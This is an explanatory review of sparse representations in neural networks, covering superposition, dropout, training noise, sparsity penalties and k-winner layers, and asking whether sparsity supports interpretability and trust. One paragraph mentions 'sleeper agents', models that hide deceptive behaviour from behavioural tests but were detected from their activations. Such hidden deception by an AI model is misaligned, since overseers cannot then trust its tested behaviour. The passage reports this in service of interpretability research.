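# Sparse representations in neural networks: do they make models more interpretable and trustworthy?

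## What sparse representations are and why they might earn trust

A sparse representation is a pattern of activity in a neural network in which only a few units are active for any one input. Researchers have pursued sparsity for several reasons, including saving energy and resisting noise, but the most important one for AI safety is that it could make models easier to understand. If only a few units are active and each stands for one thing, a person might be able to read what the model is doing and decide whether to trust it.

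A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of a whole layer form a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with one dimension per unit.

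A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a floppy ear here", that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, an Anthropic and Harvard study of very small networks. They found it too broad to count any function of the input and too narrow to count only properties that people understand, since a protein-folding model may use a chemical structure that nobody has yet understood. They settled loosely on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular. In practice, without a list of the true features, nobody can check directly whether a method has found them.

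### Local, dense and sparse codes

Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, place sparse codes between two extremes. In a local code, each item has its own unit. This is easy to read, but N units can represent only N items. In a dense code, around half the units are active for any item, and the meaning depends on the whole pattern, so a reader has to consider every unit. With 100 on-off units, a local code can represent 100 items and a fully dense one about 10³⁰. A sparse code with exactly five active units can represent about 75 million, which is enough for many purposes, and a reader has to look at only those five units.

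Földiák, in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, rates dense codes above sparse ones for capacity and for tolerance of failed units. Sparse codes allow faster learning and less interference between stored items, and they can represent several items at once, while a dense code represents one.

If the same three units in a layer fire for every input, the layer is very sparse by a count of active units per input, but knowing which units fired doesn't help a reader tell one input from another. Neuroscientists therefore also measure selectivity, meaning how few inputs activate a given unit.

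### Where the idea came from

The best-known method for learning a sparse code from data came out of research on vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges of a particular place, angle and scale. They described a small image patch I as a weighted sum of template images φ from a shared dictionary:

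I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The dictionary stays the same for all patches, while the coefficients aᵢ change from one patch to the next. Learning minimises a cost:

cost = Σ (patch − reconstruction)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The squared error penalises a poor reconstruction, and S (one choice was the absolute value) penalises activity spread over many coefficients. σ is a scaling constant, and λ sets how much weight sparseness gets relative to accuracy. For each patch, the algorithm finds the best coefficients under the current dictionary, then gradually adjusts the dictionary to reduce the remaining error.

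Olshausen and Field trained 192 templates on patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the templates were localised, oriented edges, much like the patterns the cortical cells respond to most strongly. The reconstruction error was 10 percent of the image variance. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without favouring sparseness, yields patterns that cover the whole patch.

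Their control experiment matters more for interpretability than the likeness to the brain. They built artificial images out of known parts, with few parts in each image, and the algorithm recovered those parts even where they overlapped. So if data consist of sparse parts, an algorithm that favours sparseness can find them without anyone naming them in advance. With photographs or the insides of a language model, there is no known set of parts to check the results against.

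A year later, Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, used dictionaries with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Many combinations of elements can then rebuild the same patch, and the sparseness penalty selects only the elements needed to do so. Sparse autoencoders apply much the same method to a model's activations instead of photographs.

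### Sparse activations, sparse weights and rare features

Three different things go by the name of sparsity. Activation sparsity means that most units are at zero on a given input, with a different few active on the next. Weight sparsity means that most connections between units are zero for all inputs. Ahmad and Scheinkman (2019), in *How Can We Be So Dense?*, built both into one layer, which shows the difference well. Each of their units connects to a small random subset of the layer below, and those connections are fixed for the life of the network. Then, for each input separately, only the k most active units keep their values and the rest go to zero. (Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, produces sparse activations too, but only during training.)

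A model with sparse activations may activate 20 units on an input while each of them depends on thousands of others. Sparse weights are attractive because, according to the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, they guarantee few interactions between features, provided that one takes the model's own units as the features. However, models with sparse weights are very expensive to train.

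The remaining kind of sparsity is in the data, where some features are rare whatever the network does with them. Most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text have nothing to do with Martin Luther King. Yet this rarity pushes ordinary networks away from units that a person can read.

### Superposition

At most two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features, A, B and C. It can represent them as arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's arrow, which measures how far the activation points that way. It then applies a ReLU.

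| Features active | Readouts for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two each pick up a false signal of −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is exact. When two are active, the right features still show, but at half their strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the layer is in the same state as when none are. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), whose survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through this geometry, point out that no decoder can tell whether all three features are active or none are.

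How well the scheme works depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present independently on 1 percent of inputs, 99 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, so the layer can represent a third feature with almost no drawback. If each is present on half of inputs, that share falls to 43 percent.

In what researchers call superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces superposition in small networks that had to compress features into too few dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. One network had two dimensions for five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was present on a fifth of inputs, the network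 stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was present on a tenth, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Their analysis explains the change as a balance of two terms in the training loss. Storing an extra feature reduces the error, but overlap between features adds interference. In a purely linear network, the interference always increases the loss by more than the extra feature reduces it. With a ReLU, negative interference adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, which happens more often when features are rarer.

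This makes single neurons hard to interpret. In the example above, the first unit takes the value 1 for A and −0.5 for either B or C, so its activation has no single meaning. Such a unit is called polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one. In another toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with ten features and five neurons, every neuron was monosemantic as long as features were present on at least half the inputs. When features were present on 4 percent or less, each was spread over a pair of neurons. Language has many features that are far rarer. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example, since a language model may contain information about them even though their names presumably make up fewer than one in a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

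Researchers had noticed polysemantic neurons in real networks well before this explanation. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists several such observations, including a 2020 study in which neurons of a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. The paper also distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition. If two features lie on two separate units and both arrows are rotated by 45 degrees, each unit responds to both features. The arrows are still at right angles, though, so rotating them back gives each feature its own unit again. In superposition, no choice of axes can give three features in a plane an axis each, so a reader needs a dictionary with more entries than the layer has units.

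Elhage and colleagues saw three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, look for the overlapping directions in a trained model, or combine the two. In their toy networks, a penalty on the L1 norm of the activations (the sum of their absolute values) removed superposition but raised the error. They expected the increase to be large in a serious language model.

### The argument for sparsity, premise by premise

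The case for trusting sparse models more than dense ones runs roughly like this:

1. Only a few units are active for any one input, so a person can inspect all of them.
2. Each active unit can have one meaning, which a person can state.
3. A person who knows the meanings can check the model's reasons for an output.
4. Reasons that pass such a check justify relying on the model.

Sparsity guarantees only that a small share of units is active, which can still be a large number. If 50 units are active per layer for each token, a 40-layer model reading a 500-token text produces a million activations for one answer. A person or program has to choose which of them to examine, and may choose wrongly.

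Sparsity alone doesn't give each unit a single meaning. Foldiak and Endres note that one could assign every item a random pattern with few active units. The code would be perfectly sparse, but its units would mean nothing. The hope that each unit will have one meaning rests on a further assumption, spelled out in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), that a network's activation is a sum of a few directions from a set much larger than the number of dimensions, all nearly at right angles to one another. The same paper collects evidence that some concepts don't fit this assumption. The days of the week seem to need more than one dimension, and general and specific concepts form hierarchies that ordinary sparse autoencoders fail to capture faithfully. How much of a large model does fit it is an open empirical question.

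The most ambitious aim is to check a model's reasons. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because it would let researchers rule out certain mechanisms, such as those for deliberate deception. A partial list can show that a suspicious feature is present, but it can't show that there are none.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) sets two conditions for trust based on a model's reasoning. The user has to understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process has to match what the user already considers good reasoning. A small decision tree for an expert task is perfectly transparent, but a layperson who doesn't know what good reasoning looks like in that field gains nothing from reading it.

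People can also have good reason to rely on something they don't understand. They trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses, for example, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) even defines reliance as depending on consistent performance, whether or not one understands the mechanism. That seems right for many uses, but it is weakest where a model behaves well in tests and badly afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, gives the example of "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard behavioural tests miss but that researchers have detected from activations. The review leaves open whether other methods will one day improve enough to make inspecting a model's internals unnecessary.

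### Four questions about trust

"Trustworthy" covers several properties that can come apart, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another. Four questions keep them separate.

One test of a representation is whether a person can say what each unit means. The oldest tests of this used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. In the word intrusion task, people see several words that score high on one dimension plus one that doesn't belong, and have to pick the intruder. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy rose from 57 percent on the original embeddings to 71 percent on sparse versions in a 2015 study, and from 46 to 92 percent in a 2012 study. The 2012 sparse vectors predicted human behaviour and brain scans about as well as the dense ones, so sparsity made the dimensions easier to interpret without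 adding content.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the model's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it encourages people to trust it without good reason. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest requires that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. Higher levels require that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the way claimed, and the top level requires that the account predicts what happens in cases it was not fitted to. A neat label on a unit does not by itself meet any of the higher requirements, since a model can carry information that it never uses.

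Ahmad and Scheinkman give a geometrical reason to expect sparse codes to help a model hold up under noise and shift. If a stored pattern has 24 of 1,000 units active, and a match requires sharing at least 12 of them, the pattern can lose half its active units and still match. A random pattern with 24 active units shares fewer than one of them on average, so false matches are extremely rare, whereas a random dense pattern with half its units active shares 12 on average and will often match by accident. The calculation assumes that patterns are drawn uniformly at random, but real inputs are not, and an attacker chooses inputs to be as unlike random ones as possible.

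The goal is for people to rely on a model when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of user studies, describes this as avoiding both disuse of a good system and overtrust in a bad one. Lowering trust across the board prevents overtrust only by causing disuse. In the user study *Neural Transparency* (2025), people trusted a system more after seeing a visualisation of its internal activations, but they were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The study interprets this as trust without overconfidence, but the result is equally consistent with trust that isn't based on any knowledge of the system. A test proposed by Jacovi and Miller could distinguish the two by measuring people's trust before and after secretly making the model better or worse. If trust doesn't change with the model's quality, something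 else is causing it, such as an attractive interface.

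## Dropout and training noise

Dropout randomly switches off units during training. Researchers introduced it to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits chance patterns in its training data and then does worse on new data. Dropout matters for interpretability because networks trained with it also had sparser activations and features that looked more recognisable, although the training loss contained no term for either. Later studies disagree about whether dropout makes individual units more or less likely to have a single meaning.

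### How dropout works

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, keep each unit with a probability p, typically 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs. Training on one example then goes as follows:

1. Compute a layer's activations as usual.
2. For each unit, independently draw a 1 (with probability p) or a 0, and multiply the activation by it.
3. Pass the result to the next layer and do the same there.
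4. Compute the error, and the changes to the weights, using only the units that survived.

The next example gets a fresh draw. A network with n units has 2ⁿ such thinned versions, which all share one set of weights. Once training is over, every unit stays on, and multiplying its outgoing weights by p gives the next layer the same average input as before. (Dividing the surviving activations by p during training has the same effect.)

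Dropout sets units to zero at random during training, so these zeros carry no information about the input. It can make the trained network easier to interpret only if it changes what the units learn to represent.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that dropout makes each unit more useful on its own. In ordinary training, each weight changes in whatever direction reduces the error, given what all the other units are doing, so one unit can end up correcting another's mistakes. They call this co-adaptation. Suppose unit A responds to loops but also, wrongly, to some slanted strokes, and unit B cancels A's response to the strokes. The pair works, but neither unit makes much sense alone. With dropout, B is missing half the time, so A's mistakes then go uncorrected and training pushes A to be useful without B. They compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely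 to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

A network could also protect itself against dropout by keeping many copies of each unit. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a poor solution, for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy channel. Better codes exist, and they affect whether units have single meanings.

### The 2014 autoencoder

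Srivastava and colleagues trained two autoencoders, networks that reproduce their input from a hidden layer, to see how dropout affects features. Both had 256 ReLU units and learned from MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, but only one used dropout, with p = 0.5 in the hidden layer. They reconstructed test images about equally well. The units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while no unit in the other network seemed to detect anything meaningful on its own. On a random batch of test images, the mean activation was about 0.7 with dropout and about 2.0 without it, and the activations of the dropout network had a sharp peak at zero.

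This was an early result on a small data set, and the features were judged by eye. The lower mean is weak evidence of sparsity, since halving every activation and doubling the outgoing weights would leave the output unchanged. The peak at zero is better evidence. In the same paper, dropout also made a restricted Boltzmann machine (an older type of network with on-off units) much sparser, but its features were coarser than the sharp strokes of the standard version. So sparser activations didn't always come with features that look easier to name.

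Sparsity probably isn't the main reason dropout reduces overfitting. In a comparison on MNIST, a standard penalty on large weights gave a test error of 1.62 percent. Adding an explicit sparsity penalty lowered it to 1.55 percent, and adding dropout instead lowered it to 1.25 percent.

### What the dropout penalty favours

In linear regression, one can average over all the random draws and write dropout as an ordinary penalty. Let X hold the data, with one row per example and one column per input, let y hold the targets, and let w be the weights after scaling by p. Srivastava and colleagues show that dropout on the inputs then amounts to minimising

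‖y − Xw‖² + ((1 − p)/p) ‖Γw‖²

where Γ is a diagonal matrix with one entry per input, the square root of the sum of that input's squared values. Inputs with larger values therefore get a heavier penalty on their weights, and the whole penalty grows as p falls.

With two identical inputs of unit scale, Γ changes nothing, and with p = 0.5, the factor in front is 1. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same predictions when neither input is dropped. The penalty is 1² + 0² = 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5).

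Dropout here spreads information over the available inputs instead of concentrating it in one, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a method that makes codes local. Surviving inputs count double to make up for the missing ones. If both inputs equal 1, the weights (1, 0) predict 2 half the time and 0 the other half, so the penalty, the mean squared deviation from the correct value of 1, is 1. With (0.5, 0.5), the prediction is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, which lowers the penalty to 0.5. With ten identical inputs and equal weights, it would fall to 0.1. An L1 penalty would be 1 in all three cases.

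That result depends on the loss function. Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, studied linear classifiers with the logistic loss, which is small for confident correct answers and large for confident wrong ones. They found that dropout's penalty favors putting one very large weight on a single input, more strongly than an L1 penalty does. The penalty stays below ln 2 (about 0.69) however large that weight is, but with two weighted inputs it usually grows without limit as the weights grow. A classifier is undecided when its only input is dropped, but if it has two inputs that point to opposite answers and the stronger one is dropped, it is confidently wrong. Two identical inputs never point to opposite answers, so dropout still favors spreading the weight in the example above. Whether dropout spreads or concentrates weights therefore depends on whether the inputs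 repeat each other or conflict.

Both results are about weights on inputs. For activations in the hidden layer of an autoencoder, Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, derived the penalty

p(1 − p) Σᵢ (hᵢ ‖wᵢ‖)²

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i and ‖wᵢ‖ the length of its vector of outgoing weights. (The formula assumes a linear output layer and a squared error.) Because of the square, one unit with an activation of 2 costs twice as much as two units with an activation of 1, if their outgoing weights have the same length. An activation that is already small costs almost nothing. This penalty shrinks large activations, but it gives little reason for small ones to go all the way to zero. A penalty that does drive many activations to zero came from a different noise in their analysis, Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the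 activation.

The formula alone thus doesn't explain why dropout networks are sparse, but Poole and colleagues found that they are. They trained digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units each. In both layers, dropout and Gaussian noise reduced the number of units active for a given input and made each unit active for fewer inputs. Dropout gave the sparsest first layer and Gaussian noise the sparsest second layer. Gaussian noise also gave the fewest test errors, 85 compared with 110 for dropout and 154 for no noise.

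### The case that dropout works against monosemantic units

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat a network as a noisy communication channel and come to a less hopeful view. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry without noise, D the share of units that dropout removes, and N the number of dropout layers. If the code has no redundancy, every layer loses a share D of whatever reached it, so what gets through is about

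C(1 − D)ᴺ

If the code is redundant enough for each layer to restore what the last one lost, the network can carry about

C(1 − D)

however many layers there are. With 20 percent dropout and ten layers, that is 11 percent of the original capacity against 80 percent. Training with dropout should therefore lead to redundant codes. Marshall and Kirchner conclude that it discourages monosemantic ones, because a concept with only one unit is lost whenever that unit drops out.

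A network could protect against dropout by keeping two monosemantic copies of each unit, but a mixed code needs fewer units. Suppose a layer has to pass on two unrelated numbers, a and b, and any one unit may go missing. Copying both numbers takes four units. Three units are enough if they carry a, b and a + b, since any two of them can be used to recover both numbers. The unit that carries a + b is polysemantic because it responds to two unrelated things. Redundancy will therefore tend to produce polysemantic units when capacity is scarce, though a network with plenty of units can use copies instead.

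The capacity formula describes what a good code can achieve, but training may not find such a code. To check, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep autoencoder with dropout and estimated how much information about the input reached each layer. The information did not decay exponentially with depth, so the network had learned some form of error correction. They also trained image autoencoders with different dropout rates. More dropout generally concentrated the variance of the activations in a few directions, as happens in a redundant code. They didn't check whether the units in these networks had become more polysemantic, so that part of their argument is still a prediction.

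They also left open whether a redundant code might be easier to interpret as a whole. Random mixtures of a layer's activations accounted for more of the variation in the input when the network had more dropout, which is a hint that it could be. If so, redundancy would help someone who reads the whole pattern of activations, but not someone who reads one unit at a time.

### Fewer features under dropout

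If dropout leads to redundancy, one might expect more superposition, since each feature then overlaps with more units. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found less. Their method first trains a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a larger set. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives shares pᵢ that sum to 1. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

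F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one latent has 70 percent and the other three have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons.

In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with one taken directly from the weights. The absolute numbers are less reliable because they change with the size of the sparse autoencoder and its sparsity penalty. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare networks under identical settings, as they do here and in their experiments on adversarial training.

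One study tested the effect of dropout using multi-task sparse parity. Each input has 12 data bits, in three groups of four, plus three bits that indicate which group counts. The network must determine whether the number of ones in that group is odd or even. The study trained networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 units, at dropout rates from 0 to 90 percent. As the dropout rate rose, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to 50 percent. The decline was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

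Their explanation is that dropout forces each feature to occupy several neurons, which uses up capacity, so the network drops its less essential features. This fits Marshall and Kirchner's argument, since redundancy could make single neurons more polysemantic while reducing superposition across the layer.

The experiment doesn't establish the explanation, though, because accuracy fell along with the feature count. A network that has failed to learn part of a task will have fewer features for that reason alone. The result also comes from one artificial task, and Bereska and colleagues call it preliminary.

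The forum post *Superposition and Dropout* adds dropout to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues and controls for its effect on performance. With dropout, the two-dimensional network never stored features in anything more complex than pairs of opposite directions, even when features were rare enough for the original network to store all five. Dropout also made performance worse here, but a network trained without dropout, and stopped when it reached the same performance, still had much more superposition, so poor performance alone doesn't explain the difference.

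In the same toy networks, features lined up with single neurons under dropout, the opposite of what Marshall and Kirchner predict. The post tentatively suggests that a feature spread over several neurons is more likely to have at least one of them disturbed. Suppose a feature uses two neurons and each drops out half the time. Both survive 25 percent of the time, but at least one survives 75 percent of the time. Spreading therefore makes the feature more fragile if later layers need both neurons, but safer if either is enough. In one exception to the general pattern, where features were common and differed in importance, dropout led to weak representations of the less important ones and somewhat more superposition.

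### Smaller groups of neurons, more of them redundant

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, directly measured whether neurons affect a network's output alone or in groups. They recorded each neuron only as on (+1) or off (−1) and treated the output as a function of these states. Any such function can be written as a weighted sum of products of states, with one product for every possible group of neurons. A large weight on the product of neurons 3 and 8, for example, means that the output depends on whether the two are in the same state, which studying either neuron alone would not reveal. Because the number of groups doubles with each extra neuron, their algorithm searches only for groups with large weights and leaves out neurons that duplicate others.

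In an MNIST digit classifier, the groups of neurons became smaller as dropout increased, so the code became less distributed. More neurons also became redundant with the groups already found. This makes sense because if two neurons carry information only jointly, losing either one destroys it. Smaller groups with spare neurons lose less information under dropout. Reing and colleagues varied dropout only in this network, and their method ignores how strongly a neuron is active, but theirs is the only one of these studies to measure both concentration and redundancy in the same network.

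### Sparse firing from noisy inputs

Like dropout, adding noise to the training inputs leads to sparse activations. In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the inputs and trained networks to reconstruct the clean versions. Their main network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units and learned from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The more noise they added, the fewer units were active for each image.

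The noise affects the expected loss in three ways, all of which follow from the ReLU. A unit whose weighted input is far below zero stays off despite the noise and passes none of it on, so the noise adds less to the loss when units are off most of the time. A unit whose input is close to zero flips on and off at random, so the noise also adds less when active units have inputs far above zero. If two active units have similar weights, the same noise disturbs both and the errors add up, which favours units that specialise in different parts of the data. In the experiments, networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which have no such off state, did not become sparse.

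The sparsity largely remained after Bricken and colleagues gradually removed the noise. In a small language model, noise during the first part of training reduced the share of active neurons in the three layers from 17, 18 and 30 percent to 6, 2 and 13 percent, with no significant loss of performance. Other networks did worse. AlexNet, an older image classifier, lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on new images, and its apparent sparsity came from dead neurons, which never fire for any input. A layer of mostly dead neurons is just a smaller dense layer, so counting zeros would overstate its sparsity. In the main network, the sparse code formed before any neurons died.

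Noise in the labels can also make activations sparse. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) reports sparse activation patterns in experiments ranging from a single neuron trained with wrong labels to a standard image classifier trained with softened labels. It finds that the result doesn't depend on the exact type of noise.

When Bricken and colleagues trained their networks on photographs, many units became detectors of edges or spots, much like the templates of Olshausen and Field. Bricken's group suggests that noisy training might reduce polysemanticity, but they didn't test whether each unit had a single meaning.

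### Whether these findings can all hold

Most of the apparent disagreement comes from measuring different things.

| Study | Source of noise | Measure | Change with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Dropout | Size of activations | Smaller, with a peak at zero |
| Poole and colleagues | Dropout, Gaussian | Active units per input, active inputs per unit | Fewer of both |
| Marshall and Kirchner | Dropout | Redundancy, from the spread of variance | More |
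| Bereska and colleagues | Dropout | Effective features in the whole layer | Fewer |
| *Superposition and Dropout* | Dropout | Overlap between known features | Less, with an exception |
| Reing and colleagues | Dropout | Size of joint groups, redundant neurons | Smaller groups, more redundancy |
| Bricken and colleagues | Gaussian, on inputs | Active units per input | Fewer |

Only the studies by Srivastava, Poole, Bricken and their colleagues concern activation sparsity. The others examine how many features a layer holds or how it distributes them across neurons.

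Nearly all of these results could be true of the same layer. For example, a layer of 12 units might hold eight features in overlapping groups before dropout and four features after it, each represented by three interchangeable units. An input with one feature then activates three of the 12 units, so the code is sparse. The code is also highly redundant, and it holds half as many features as before. The joint groups are small because any one of the three units is enough to read the feature.

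Four features with three copies each would concentrate the variance in four directions. Marshall and Kirchner found such concentration, but Poole and colleagues found that noise made activations less correlated and spread the variance more evenly. Marshall and Kirchner trained deep autoencoders on photographs, while Poole and colleagues trained shallow classifiers on digits. The task or the depth may explain the difference, but nobody seems to have tested this.

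In the imagined layer, every unit is monosemantic. If some of the copies were mixtures like a + b, the layer could still be sparse and redundant and hold few features, but those units would have no single meaning. Results from the toy networks suggest that dropout aligns features with individual neurons, while the coding argument suggests that networks mix features when they are short of capacity. Finding out which happens in a realistic network would require labeling the units of matched models trained with and without dropout. In these studies, the closest thing to such a test is a visual inspection of the weights.

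## Sparse activations by design

Dropout makes activations sparse only as a side effect. Designers can also encourage sparsity directly, either by adding a term to the training loss or by changing the function that turns a unit's input into its activation. Each method builds in a prior, an assumption made before training about what activations should look like.

### Penalties on activations

The simplest method penalises the L1 norm of the activations. Suppose a unit would ideally have the positive activation c, and the loss rises by (a − c)²/2 when its actual activation is a. With a penalty of λ|a|, the best choice is

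a = max(c − λ, 0)

With an L1 penalty and λ = 0.5, an ideal activation of 0.3 becomes 0 and one of 2 becomes 1.5. A squared penalty of λa²/2 shrinks an ideal activation c to c/(1 + λ), so 0.3 becomes 0.2 and no nonzero activation reaches zero. The L1 penalty corresponds to a prior with a sharp peak at zero and long tails, in which most activations are tiny and a few are large, while the squared penalty corresponds to a bell curve. A drawback of the L1 penalty is that it also shrinks activations that should be large.

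Khan and Stavness (2019), in *Sparseout*, describe another established penalty, which compares each unit's average activation with a preset target. It limits how active each unit is across the data, but it doesn't directly limit how many units are active on one input. Their own method, Sparseout, changes the noise that dropout adds. With probability 1 − p, a unit's activation a becomes

a − |a|^(q/2)

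and otherwise it becomes

a + |a|^(q/2) · (1 − p)/p

The average is still a, and the variance is |a|^q · (1 − p)/p. For a generalised linear model (one that passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a fixed function), Khan and Stavness show that this noise acts approximately as a penalty on |a|^q. If q = 2 and activations are never negative, the noise is ordinary dropout.

The exponent q matters most for small activations. With p = 0.5, an activation of 0.01 gets noise of ±0.01 at q = 2 but ±0.1 at q = 1, ten times its size. A low q therefore pushes small activations toward zero, which dropout hardly does. Poole and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with the same variance pattern as q = 1 favours zeros.

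Khan and Stavness then tested whether sparser activations improve performance. They used a convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image, to classify photographs. They also used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, to predict the next word. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word, so lower is better in every column.

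| Activations | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-100 error (%) | Penn Treebank perplexity | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparser (q = 1.5 for images, 1.75 for text) | 7.58 | 25.87 | 60.57 | 67.17 |
| Dropout | 4.59 | 21.66 | 62.13 | 68.34 |
| Denser (q = 2.5 for images, 2.25 for text) | 3.63 | 19.07 | 62.70 | 70.18 |

Sparser activations helped with language and hurt with images. Khan and Stavness suggest that language has many rare features while small photographs have dense ones, but they note that the network architectures also differed, which may explain the contrast. The advantage of denser activations over dropout is also doubtful, because the original paper on this image network reported dropout errors of 3.89 and 18.85 percent, much closer to the denser results. Sparser activations did much worse than either dropout baseline.

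Penalties can also fail to produce sparsity. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried an L1 penalty on small language models. They found that it did little to reduce the number of active units and was hard to tune, and they abandoned it.

### Keeping only the k largest

A k-winner layer fixes the number of active units by keeping only the top k. These units keep their full activation values, which avoids the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty. Using the same k for every input implies that a blank page needs as many active units as a crowded street.

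Competition of this kind tends to produce a few permanent winners. Ahmad and Scheinkman counter this by multiplying each unit's activation, for the ranking only, by

b = exp(β(k/n − d))

where n is the number of units and d the share of recent inputs on which the unit won. With β = 1.5 and a target of 10 percent, a unit that never wins gets a factor of 1.16, and one that always wins gets 0.26.

They want all units to win equally often because sparse codes rarely collide when the network uses the whole space of possible codes. Take a layer of 100 units with 5 active, and count the codes that share at least three active units with a given code. A code that shares exactly b of them takes b from the 5 active units and the other 5 − b from the 95 inactive ones:

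- three shared: C(5,3) · C(95,2) = 10 · 4,465 = 44,650
- four shared: C(5,4) · C(95,1) = 5 · 95 = 475
- five shared: 1

There are 75,287,520 possible codes with 5 of 100 units active, and 45,126 of them share at least 3 active units with a given code, so a random code matches it this closely with a probability of about 0.0006. For dense codes with 50 of 100 units active, the probability of sharing at least 60 percent of the active units is about 0.036, or 60 times as high. With 1,000 units and still 5 active, the probability of sharing at least 3 is about 0.0000006, a thousandth of the probability with 100 units.

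Real activations vary in size rather than being just on or off. Ahmad and Scheinkman found that false matches become more common when the inputs are large relative to the matching threshold, because even one shared unit can then be enough for a match.

In 2019, researchers tested whether sparse activations help with noisy inputs. They turned 0 to 50 percent of the pixels in MNIST digits nearly white, in 11 steps, and counted correct answers over all steps. A dense network with two convolutional layers got 97,040 of 110,000 right, and a sparse one got 103,764. On clean digits, the dense network was slightly more accurate, at 99.31 percent against 99.09. For spoken digits mixed with white noise, the totals were 8,730 for the dense network and 11,233 for the sparse one. Adding 50 percent dropout to the dense network lowered its total to 7,681, so dropout was no substitute for sparse activations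 in this test.

The networks in these tests also had sparse weights, but variants of the digit network test the effects of sparse weights and sparse activations separately. The score was still 100,322 with sparse activations and dense weights. It fell to 70,566, far below the fully dense network's score, with sparse weights leading into a last hidden layer of dense activations. The tests used small networks and random noise, and they measured only accuracy, not whether a person could interpret the units.

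### Softmax linear units

Softmax linear units were an attempt to make neurons readable in large language models. Such models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between tokens and feedforward layers process each token separately. In the feedforward layers, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, with

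SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

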